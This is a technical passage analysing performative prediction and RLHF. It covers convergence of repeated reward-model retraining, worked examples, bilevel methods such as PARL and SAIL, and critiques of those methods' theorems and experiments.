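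A better proof cannot improve the general threshold. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs problems on which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient descent has the same threshold, $\gamma/L$. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just beyond this threshold, finding a stable model is as hard in the worst case as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. These results describe worst cases, and a particular loop can settle down well outside the theorem's conditions.

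### Whether RLHF meets the conditions

Smoothness is the easiest condition to satisfy. For a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in bounded features, the curvature of the loss on one comparison is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the two responses' features. A neural reward model has no such general bound and its loss isn't convex, so the theorem can only be a guide for real systems.

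Even for linear rewards, the loss on a single comparison is not strongly convex. The comparison provides information about the reward only along the direction in which the two responses differ, so the loss is flat in every other direction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes this point about log loss without a regulariser. The proof above only needs the average loss to be strongly convex, which a varied set of comparisons can provide. But the average curvature vanishes as the policy concentrates on one response and usable comparisons run out. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ guarantees a curvature of at least $\lambda$, but it also pulls all reward differences towards zero.

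Wolf and colleagues argue that small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the policy that PPO finds, so the map from reward model to data is generally not $\varepsilon$-sensitive and the theorem does not apply. They make this argument in a paragraph, without a proof or measurement.

Whether it is literally true depends on the KL penalty. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies can jump when nothing regularises the policy. If two responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change can move all the probability from one to the other. An entropy penalty removes the jumps, and a KL penalty works the same way. The exact solution $\pi_r\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ is a softmax with inverse temperature $1/\beta$. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) bounds its sensitivity to the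 rewards by $1/\beta$. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) tightens the bound to $1/(2\beta)$, which cannot be improved, so if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no response's probability changes by more than $\delta/(2\beta)$.

The exact solution's sensitivity to reward changes is finite, but it grows as $1/\beta$. A reward change of 0.05 can move a response's probability by at most 2.5 percentage points at $\beta=1$ and by about 25 at $\beta=0.1$. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta=0.0001$ in their experiments. At that value, raising one response's reward by 0.0002 and lowering another's by the same amount can move 76% of the probability between them. Their conclusion is therefore right for their setting, though "too sensitive" would describe the solution better than "not sensitive in the bounded sense". PPO stops after a limited number of steps, which may keep the policy from moving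 as far as the exact solution would.

Lowering $\beta$ hurts twice. It raises the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, and it concentrates the policy, which lowers the curvature $\gamma$.

### A reward model that only measures length

A small example shows both effects. A prompt has three possible responses, of lengths 0, 1 and 2, with true rewards 0, 1.5 and 1. The starting policy $\pi_0$ is uniform. The reward model is $\theta\times\text{length}$, so it can favor longer or shorter responses but can't rank the medium one highest. In every round, the policy is the exact solution $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\exp(\theta\cdot\text{length}(y)/\beta)$, and there are unlimited preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

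Let $p_0,p_1,p_2$ be the current policy's probabilities for the three responses. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the next $\theta$:

$$p_0p_1\big[\sigma(1.5)-\sigma(\theta)\big] + p_1p_2\big[\sigma(-0.5)-\sigma(\theta)\big] + 2p_0p_2\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(2\theta)\big] = 0.$$

Each bracket is the true win rate of the longer response minus its predicted win rate. The last term has a factor of 2 because its two responses differ by two units of length. Only the weights change from round to round. The table gives the fitted $\theta$, followed by the mean true reward of the resulting policy. The mean true reward under the starting policy $\pi_0$ is 0.83.

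| Round | Latest data only, β = 0.2 | Latest data only, β = 1 | All data so far, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 (1.04) | 0.46 (0.96) | 0.46 (1.04) |
| 2 | −0.21 (0.44) | 0.31 (0.92) | 0.35 (1.05) |
| 3 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.36 (0.94) | 0.26 (1.05) |
| 4 | −0.44 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.93) | 0.21 (1.03) |
| 5 | 1.22 (1.00) | 0.35 (0.93) | 0.19 (1.03) |

When $\beta=0.2$ and the reward model is trained on only the latest data, it alternates between favoring longer and shorter responses. In the first round, all three responses are equally common. The shortest one loses most of its comparisons, so the reward model favors longer responses. Each extra unit of length then multiplies a response's odds by ten, and the new policy writes the longest response 90% of the time. In the second round, about 90% of the pairs with two different responses compare the longest with the medium one, and people prefer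 the medium one 62% of the time. The reward model now favors shorter responses, and the policy switches to the shortest one. Most comparisons in the third round are between the shortest and medium responses, which lead the reward model to favor longer responses again.

The swings grow until $\theta$ alternates between about 1.27 and −0.49, with mean true rewards of 1.00 and 0.12. The labels are unlimited and people's preferences never change, so neither sampling noise nor shifting preferences can be the cause. The average curvature of the loss also falls, from 0.29 in the first round to 0.007 in the fourth, because by then the policy writes the same response 98.5% of the time.

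Even at $\beta=0.2$, a stable reward model exists at $\theta\approx0.18$. Retraining doesn't converge to it because each round makes a small deviation about 1.5 times as large and reverses its sign. At $\beta=1$ the policy reacts less, and a deviation from the stable point near 0.35 shrinks to a third of its size each round. Deviations shrink rather than grow once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.32. With the larger penalty the loop settles, but at a mean true reward of 0.93, below the 1.02 of the stable point at $\beta=0.2$.

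The best value of $\theta$ for users differs from the stable point. At $\beta=0.2$, mean true reward is highest, at 1.05, when $\theta\approx0.31$. The model that Perdomo and colleagues would call optimal, which has the lowest prediction loss on its own data, is at $\theta\approx0.10$ and gives only 0.96. A developer who minimised that loss exactly would end up with a worse policy than one who reached the stable point.

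All of this depends on the reward model being misspecified, since a model that could score each response separately would learn the same scores in every round. The convergence theorem makes no assumption about whether the model can represent the true reward.

### Keeping old data

The last column of the table shows the effect of fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far, with rounds of equal size. In the second round this gives $\theta=0.35$ instead of −0.21. Two-thirds of the first round's pairs contain two different responses, but only 18% of the second round's do, so the first round supplies about four-fifths of the usable comparisons. In later rounds $\theta$ falls gradually toward the stable point at 0.18 without overshooting. Khorsandi and colleagues prove in general that any stable point of retraining on the latest data is also a stable point of retraining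 on pooled data, so pooling changes whether the loop converges but not the points it could converge to.

They prove a modest guarantee for pooling. Under somewhat different conditions, averaging the data of the last two rounds extends the convergence threshold by a factor of $2/\sqrt3$, or about 15%. They obtain no better bound from averaging more rounds. In the length example at $\beta=0.2$, training on the last two rounds gives 0.46, 0.35, −0.13, 0.45, 0.50 and −0.22, and the swings keep growing. To settle, the loop needs the first round's varied comparisons, which this scheme discards after the second fit.

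Farina and Perdomo get a much broader guarantee by requiring a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. To use the mixture, the developer draws one of the $T$ models at random. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that its members induce. They prove that any "no-regret" algorithm produces such a mixture, however the models affect the data. An algorithm has no regret if its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$. Retraining on the whole history has this property when the loss is strongly convex. In the earlier example with no stable model, retraining on the whole history brings the predictions ever closer to ½, while retraining on the latest data makes them jump between 0 and 1.

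The reason is that regret guarantees hold even if an adversary picks each step's data after seeing the model, so they also hold when the distribution merely reacts to the model. Each data point is a fresh draw from $D(\theta_t)$, so the differences between observed and expected losses average out. The length example shows why the condition on regret matters. A coin flip between the two models in the limiting cycle at $\beta=0.2$ is not a stable mixture, because each model predicts its own data badly and a reward model that ignored length would do better on both sets of data.

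For the logistic loss that reward models use, a different algorithm (online Newton step) reduces the gap from stability to the order of $d\log T/T$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of comparisons. This rate is fast for small models. But for a linear reward with 4,096 features and 60,000 comparisons, $d\log T/T$ is about 0.75 before any constants, which is more than the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random. The procedure also redeploys the model after every comparison, which is rarely practical with human labelling.

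Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared redeploying often with collecting more data first. In their simulations, redeploying after every example worked better when the model had a weak effect on the data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong. Large RLHF rounds resemble waiting. They reduce noise, but as the length example shows, even unlimited data per round can't stabilise a loop that reacts too strongly.

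Developers also usually ship one model rather than a random draw from several. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the early conditions on the loss and sensitivity, but this result does not cover the cases where the mixture was most needed.

### When the policy itself is the model

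In performative reinforcement learning, the policy, rather than the reward model, changes the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the reward and the transitions (the probabilities of what happens after each action) depend on the policy in use. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. RLHF with one response per prompt is a special case in which the policy affects the reward through retraining but doesn't affect the transitions.

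Their example of a stable but suboptimal policy has two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy picks $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ gives $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$. Always picking $b$ is stable and gives an average reward of $\tfrac12$. Setting $\theta=\tfrac14$ increases the average to $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because picking $a$ some of the time raises the reward for $b$. But a learner that treats the current rewards as fixed would stop picking $a$, since its reward is lower.

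Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the regularisation is strong enough compared with the environment's sensitivity. For a single prompt with no later consequences, their condition reduces to $\lambda>24\varepsilon_r$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of a quadratic penalty and $\varepsilon_r$ is the sensitivity of the reward to the policy. They write that the result extends to other strongly convex penalties. This agrees with the length example, where a large enough $\beta$ stops the swings. The bound is far too conservative to guide practice, since with 20,000 prompts as separate states the same formula requires $\lambda$ to exceed 68 million times $\varepsilon_r$. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends convergence to large problems that a limited set of features can describe.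 Its finite-data result requires a coverage condition, which a concentrating policy may violate.

The newest results drop the sensitivity condition by using mixtures of policies. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's members create. Local stability only rules out first-order gains from small changes to the policy. Mandal proves that an algorithm can always reach local stability, at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Global stability is sometimes impossible, even for mixtures, but only because the policy changes the transitions. With one response per prompt, this obstacle disappears, and the gap from global stability shrinks to zero however abruptly the reward changes with the policy.

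Hedge, the algorithm behind the global result, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its estimated value in every round. For one-response RLHF, this is equivalent to using the previous round's policy as the reference. A moving reference therefore has a stability guarantee that a fixed one lacks, at least for the mixture of all rounds' policies and with small enough steps. But the guarantee applies to the learned rewards, and a moving reference no longer limits the policy's distance from $\pi_0$. Convergence is also slow. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds, and published loops with large batches often run only three rounds.

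Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead and give the first algorithm that provably reaches it in polynomial time, again provided that the regularisation outweighs the environment's response. The algorithm estimates how the environment reacts by testing slightly altered policies, and in RLHF each test would require new comparisons and a new reward model. A harder problem is that their theory treats the reward as real, whereas in RLHF it is an estimate. If a policy were trained to maximise the learned reward, taking into account its own effect on the reward model, it would score higher by producing data that make the reward model overrate it. Bilevel objectives, which also account for the policy's effect on the data, therefore have to specify whose judgement of the final responses counts.

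## Treating reward learning and policy training as one optimisation problem

A developer who alternates between fitting a reward model and training a policy treats the comparisons as fixed at every fit. Bilevel RLHF drops that simplification. It looks for the reward that best predicts people's choices between responses written by the policy that is optimal for that same reward:

$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r(\cdot|x)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big],\qquad \pi_r=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big].$$

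In the combined problem, the upper level is the choice of reward $r$ and the lower level is the choice of policy $\pi_r$. Changing $r$ changes $\pi_r$, which changes the preference pairs in the loss. In the terms of performative prediction, a solution to this problem is an optimal model, whereas repeated retraining is meant to reach a stable one.

### Differentiating through the policy

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) brought this formulation to RLHF for simulated robots. In their general version, the upper-level objective can be any measure of policy quality. For RLHF they use the prediction loss above, and they argue that earlier methods ignore where the data come from and therefore fit the reward to the wrong objective.

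Gradient descent on the upper level requires knowing how the optimal policy responds to a small change in the reward. Let $\phi$ be the reward parameters, $\theta$ the policy parameters and $V(\phi,\theta)$ the lower-level objective. At the optimal policy $\theta^*(\phi)$ the gradient $\nabla_\theta V$ is zero, and it has to remain zero as $\phi$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\phi} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

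The gradient of the upper-level loss that accounts for how the optimal policy changes with the reward is called a hypergradient. Computing it takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per policy parameter, which is $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. The PARL algorithm takes a fixed number of policy-gradient steps for each reward, uses the resulting policy in place of the optimal one, and then updates the reward once.

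Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared hypergradient falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer help, but not necessarily the best reward. The proof assumes exact gradients, so $T$ is not the number of labels. It also assumes that the matrix above has no eigenvalues near zero. A softmax policy with a free parameter for every action violates this assumption, because adding the same constant to all the parameters leaves the policy unchanged and produces an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Fixing one parameter would remove that zero eigenvalue.

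The experiments used a walking robot and two manipulation tasks. A program labelled pairs of trajectories according to the true reward, with some human-like mistakes. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods to solve a task. The main baseline, PEBBLE, also collects preferences repeatedly and alternates between reward and policy updates, so both methods had fresh data.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

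Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives. They let the policy differ from the optimal one during training and charge for the difference:

$$\min_{r,\,\pi}\;\; \text{prediction loss on pairs from } \pi \;+\; \lambda\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which $\pi$ falls short of the lower-level optimum. If the prediction loss can vary by at most $C$ and $\lambda\ge C/\delta$, a policy that falls short by more than $\delta$ incurs a penalty larger than any possible reduction in prediction loss. Minimising the sum therefore solves the original problem up to a lower-level gap of about $\delta$.

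For a language model with one response per prompt and a KL penalty, the bracket equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$, by the identity behind the exact solution $\pi_r$. Lowering this term by changing the reward means raising the reward of responses that the current policy generates and lowering the reward of responses that $\pi_r$ generates. The reward model is thus trained partly to fit people's choices and partly to make the current policy look optimal. When $\lambda$ is large, the second influence can be strong until the two policies agree.

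The number of iterations needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ grows like $\lambda\epsilon^{-1}\log(\lambda^2/\epsilon)$, and each outer step requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward. An alternative penalty based on the values of individual actions allows $\lambda$ to grow like $\delta^{-1/2}$ instead of $\delta^{-1}$.

Neither paper bounds the number of samples needed when gradients are noisy, as they are in real training. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such bound for parameterised policies, of order $\epsilon^{-3}$. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) reduced it to $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. These results measure how quickly an algorithm solves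 the bilevel problem, not whether the solution is a good reward.

### SAIL: from two levels to one

For language models there is a shortcut, because the lower level has a known solution. Ding and colleagues use it as DPO does, replacing the reward in the upper level with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ for a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$. This leaves a single problem:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(x,y^+,y^-)\big],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\Big).$$

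This is the DPO objective, except that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ rather than a fixed dataset. Shen and colleagues noted the same connection in a remark four months earlier but did not build an algorithm on it.

Since $\theta$ appears both in $F_\theta$ and in the distribution of responses, the product rule produces two gradient terms:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big]}_{\text{DPO term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)\,F_\theta\big]}_{\text{moving-data term}}.$$

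The usual gradient omits the moving-data term. This term requires no Hessian and little extra computation, because $F_\theta$ is a number that multiplies gradients of log-probabilities.

$F_\theta$ is the log of the probability that the model assigned to the label. Subtracting a constant from it doesn't change the average of the moving-data term, so only differences between pairs matter. The term makes the policy generate more of the pairs whose labels the model predicts well and fewer of those it predicts badly. Ding and colleagues describe this as encouraging diverse responses and efficient exploration. There is some truth to this, because the label for two identical responses is a coin flip, so the term discourages the policy from writing the same response every time. But it also discourages pairs of different responses that are equally good. And if the model is confidently wrong about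 a pair, the term makes the policy less likely to generate the comparison that would correct the model.

### Why the true reward is not the optimum

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent the true reward $r^*$. At $r^*$ the DPO term is zero on average, because the true reward is the best fit to labels on any set of pairs. The remaining moving-data term is in general not zero, because some small change to the policy would make the labels easier to predict.

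Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. A's true reward is higher by 1, so people prefer it 73% of the time. Let $\pi_0$ be uniform and $\beta=1$. If the fitted reward gap is $g$, the policy writes A with probability $\sigma(g)$, and two independent samples differ with probability $w=2\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$. Counting identical pairs as coin flips, as the SAIL objective does, the bilevel loss is

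$$L(g)=(1-w)\log 2+w\Big[-\sigma(1)\log\sigma(g)-\sigma(-1)\log\sigma(-g)\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is lowest at the true gap, $g=1$. The whole loss is lowest near $g=0.80$, where it is 0.647, compared with 0.650 at the true gap. A smaller gap makes the policy sample A and B more evenly, which replaces some identical pairs, whose labels are unpredictable, with pairs of A and B, whose labels are easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the slightly worse prediction on the pairs of A and B raises it.

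At $\beta=1$ the damage is small, but it grows as the KL penalty weakens, because the same reward gap then concentrates the policy more.

| β | Fitted gap that minimises the bilevel loss | Share of A at that gap | Share of A under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 69% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 76% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 81% | 99.995% |

With unlimited labels, ordinary retraining, which ignores the dependence, recovers a gap of 1 in every round for all three values of $\beta$. So in this example, the method that Ding and colleagues call suboptimal finds the right policy, while the exact solution of their objective does not.

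When labels are limited, the moving-data term helps by keeping the comparisons informative. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy that is optimal for the true reward almost never writes B, so a round of 20,000 pairs would contain about two that compare A with B. At the bilevel optimum, 31% of pairs do, but the policy writes B, the worse response, 19% of the time. Keeping the first round's comparisons, half of which compare A with B, supplies the same information without making the policy's responses worse.

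A misspecified reward model doesn't justify the bilevel objective either. In the earlier length example at $\beta=0.2$, the bilevel solution gave a worse policy than the stable reward. The bilevel solution does avoid the swings caused by retraining on only the latest data, but small gradient steps on fresh pairs would also have avoided them and would have ended at the stable reward.

Ding and colleagues criticise methods that ignore the dependence and claim that their own procedure "converges to ground truth with provable guarantees", but their paper contains no theorem showing this. The two-response example rules out the claim for the objective as written, since even perfect optimisation would miss the true reward. The extra term could still help a real training run with few labels and an imperfect optimiser, but that has to be tested by experiment.

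The problem comes from using prediction loss as the measure of success. The general version of PARL allows a different upper-level objective, such as the average human rating of the policy's responses. Accounting for the policy's dependence on the reward would then serve the intended goal, but someone would have to measure those ratings independently of the reward model.

### What SAIL does in practice

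The runs that Ding and colleagues report are much closer to DPO than the derivation suggests. They draw most training pairs from a fixed preference dataset and only a fraction from a new source, and they multiply the extra gradient terms by a coefficient below one. Three variants differ in the new source:

- **DDP** keeps the dataset's responses but sometimes relabels them with the policy's own implied preferences.
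- **DPP** samples new responses from the policy and has the policy label them.
- **DPR** samples new responses from the policy and has a reward model, fitted in advance, label them.

None of the three collects new human labels during training. The mixing also protects against the problem in the two-response example. If 70% of pairs come from $\pi_0$ with correct labels, 30% come from the current policy, and the moving-data term has a coefficient of 0.3, the fitted gap is at least 0.96 for all three values of $\beta$ in the table above. This mixing ratio and coefficient were the best settings for DPR.

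Self-labelling adds a further gradient term, because the labels now depend on $\theta$ too. Its effect follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the policy's implied probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the labels follow $p$, the DPO term averages to $p\,\nabla\log p+(1-p)\nabla\log(1-p)=\nabla p-\nabla p=0$, so the policy learns nothing from its own labels in the usual way. The additional term is

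$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\nabla F_\theta\big]=\nabla\big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big].$$

The bracket is the negative entropy of the label, so following this gradient makes the policy more certain of whatever it already prefers. The results for DDP fit this account. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, trained on 10,000 safety comparisons, DDP increased the gap between the implied rewards of winners and losers by 0.45 more than DPO did, compared with 0.03 more for each of the other variants. Yet its win rate rose by only 3.9 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for DPP and 11.4 for DPR. DDP added 12% to training time, DPP added 86%, and DPR added 189%.

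Ding and colleagues then trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. GPT-4 judged how often the new responses beat the dataset's preferred ones. The second number in each cell is the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of 10.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DDP | DPP | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 31.3%, 8.26 | 34.2%, 8.44 | 40.9%, 8.15 | 46.7%, 8.55 | 42.3%, 8.37 |
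| Llama-3 (8B) | 34.0%, 8.10 | 39.1%, 8.05 | 36.4%, 8.08 | 50.4%, 8.33 | 47.2%, 8.61 |

The variants that sample new responses clearly beat DPO on win rate, and in three of four cases on MT-Bench. DDP, which uses no new responses, was worse than DPO on Llama-3. DPR also had by far the highest reward-model scores, but this is weak evidence because the same reward model supplied its training labels.

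These results provide little evidence about the effect of the moving-data term, because DPO here is offline, and DPP and DPR add both fresh responses and extra gradients. A comparison with iterative DPO, using the same responses but without the extra terms, would separate the two effects. Ding and colleagues did not make iterative DPO a main baseline because of the resources it requires, although they report a significant improvement over iterative RLHF methods in their abstract.

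The derivation multiplies the log-probability gradients by $F_\theta$, but the code in the paper's appendix multiplies them by $F_\theta$ divided by the response's log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so this reverses the sign of the moving-data term. It also shrinks the term, by a factor of 200 for a response with a log-probability of −200. If the experiments used this code, the gains of DPP and DPR cannot be evidence for the term in the derivation.

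Wu and colleagues later reran SAIL and found smaller gains. On UltraFeedback, SAIL beat the reference response 15% of the time with Phi-3 and 23% with Llama-3, compared with 11% and 22% for DPO. On the safety dataset, with the small Qwen model, it won 29% of the time, compared with 26% for DPO. These win rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since even the DPO baselines differ widely, but SAIL's lead over DPO on Llama-3 was only one point, down from 8 to 11 points in the earlier results.

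### Looking for a convergence guarantee

Wu and colleagues ask whether gradient ascent on the SAIL objective finds its best policy. The performance difference lemma would usually help to prove this, but it requires a fixed reward. With one response per prompt and a fixed reward $r$, write $V_r(\pi)$ for the average reward of $\pi$. The lemma then states that

$$V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r(y)-V_r(\pi)\big].$$

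The quantity in brackets is the advantage of a response over the current policy's average. If no response has a positive advantage, no other policy can do better. Now let the reward change with the policy, from $r$ to $r'$. The difference becomes

$$V_{r'}(\pi')-V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r(y)-V_r(\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r'(y)-r(y)\big].$$

The last term can be positive even when every advantage is zero, so checking the advantages no longer shows that a policy is optimal. In SAIL, $F_\theta$ serves as the reward and depends on $\theta$, so Wu and colleagues rely on the curvature of $J$ instead. If $J$ is strongly concave (meaning $-J$ is strongly convex), it has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find.

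They assume a log-linear policy, $\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, with fixed features $\psi$ of length at most 1. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Their first theorem states that $J$ is strongly concave within a distance $B$ of the starting point $\theta_0$ if $\beta B<0.174$.

Even as stated, this region is tiny. For a log-linear policy, the implied reward gap between two responses is $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)^\top(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))$. The feature difference has length at most 2, so the gap is at most $2\beta B$, or 0.348. Since $\sigma(0.348)=0.586$, every policy in the region implies that people prefer any response to any other less than 59% of the time. The region therefore contains no policy that represents a 73% preference, such as the one in the two-response example. Making $\beta$ smaller lets the parameters move further but does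 not change the 59% limit.

The theorem is also wrong as stated. The proof splits the curvature into four parts and bounds each, but one of the bounds omits a minus sign, so a harmful contribution counts as a helpful one. With the sign restored, the same argument gives a lower bound proportional to $-2\beta B-e^{2\beta B}$, which is negative for every $B$ and so guarantees no concave region.

A two-response case confirms that this is more than a gap in the proof. Let $\pi_0$ write A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, let people prefer A 90% of the time, and set $\beta=0.1$. With $\theta$ as the log-odds of A and $p$ its probability, the second derivative of $J$ at the starting point is

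$$2p(1-p)\,\beta\Big[(1-2p)(2\cdot0.9-1)-\frac{\beta}{4}\Big]=0.32\cdot0.1\cdot0.455\approx+0.015.$$

It is positive, so $J$ curves upwards at $\theta_0$. Moving towards A improves the predictions and also produces more pairs that compare A with B, and each effect makes the other more valuable. The case where people like a rare response is not unusual in RLHF.

### Adding a second KL penalty

To obtain concavity over a larger region, Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty and call the result SAIL-RevKL:

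$$J_\gamma(\theta)=J(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)\big].$$

They call this a reverse KL penalty, although in RLHF that name usually refers to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the direction in the standard objective. The penalty here, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes very large if $\pi_\theta$ gives any of them a probability close to zero. It therefore discourages the policy from concentrating on a few responses, which would make later comparisons uninformative. Up to a constant, it is the loss from supervised fine-tuning on text sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a log-linear policy, its curvature is the covariance of the features under $\pi_\theta$, which is positive semidefinite.

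How large $\gamma$ has to be depends on a quantity $\varepsilon$ that the theorem leaves undefined. The appendix requires $\varepsilon\le\beta\sigma(-2\beta B)$, where $B$ is now the radius of the whole permitted parameter set. Choosing the largest allowed value turns the condition into

$$\gamma>4e^{2\beta B}-4\log\big(2+e^{2\beta B}+e^{-2\beta B}\big).$$

For $\beta B=0.5$ this requires $\gamma>4.4$, and for $\beta B=1$ it requires $\gamma>20$. The experiments designed to match the theory used $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.1. At $\gamma=0.1$ the condition allows $\beta B$ up to 0.184 instead of 0.174, which raises the limit on implied preferences from 58.6% to 59.1%.

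This condition was derived with the same missing sign. Correcting that and a stray factor of 2 gives $\gamma>2e^{2\beta B}+4\beta B$. The corrected theorem holds, but it requires $\gamma$ to exceed 2 however small the region is, and that is at least twenty times the largest value in those experiments. The requirement is for the worst case, and in the counterexample above, a $\gamma$ of about 0.09 is enough to make the objective concave at the starting point.

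### Rates and the optimum they lead to

Wu and colleagues report that reaching a point where the average squared gradient is at most $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. They present this as an improvement on the $\epsilon^{-3}$ of Gaur and colleagues, which they attribute to SAIL's special structure. But in their appendix they prove the same $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate for the original SAIL objective, with no added penalty and for any smooth policy, so the improvement doesn't depend on the new penalty. The 2026 hypergradient result has since given the same exponent for bilevel reinforcement learning in general.

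The stronger result is that, with strong concavity, the gap to the global best value of $J_\gamma$ falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ samples. In the printed proof, each step multiplies the gap by at least $\kappa-1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This factor is below 1 only if $\kappa<1.62$, which few realistic problems would satisfy. But the appendix also bounds the distance between the parameters and their optimum. If the optimum lies inside the permitted set, that bound gives the same rate for any $\kappa$ with a small enough step size.

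Large values of $\kappa$ still make convergence slow. The guarantee requires a lower bound on the Fisher information, which here means a lower bound on the covariance of the features. Feature vectors of length at most 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so with 1,000 features the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance is at most 0.001. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the largest curvature, but they find it too large for a meaningful rate and assume a smaller one.

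The optimum in the global guarantee, the maximum of $J_\gamma$ over a bounded set of parameters, is two steps removed from the policy that is best for people. Wu and colleagues bound the first step, from the maximum of $J_\gamma$ to the maximum of $J$, by a multiple of $\gamma^2/\mu_\gamma^2$, where $\mu_\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of $J_\gamma$. A developer can't eliminate this error by shrinking $\gamma$, because positive curvature is guaranteed only when $\gamma$ is above its threshold. The analysis doesn't bound the second step, from the maximum of $J$ to the true reward. In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the true gap is 1, the maximum of $J$ is at 0.80, and adding the penalty with $\gamma=0.1$ moves it to about 0.67.

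The experiments are more favourable than the theory. On UltraFeedback, with ordinary fine-tuning, SAIL-RevKL raised the win rate over plain SAIL from 15% to 30% for Phi-3 and from 23% to 34% for Llama-3. On the safety dataset, the win rate rose from 29% to 43%. In four simulated control tasks, SAIL-RevKL improved on SAIL by 0.09 to 0.87 standard deviations.

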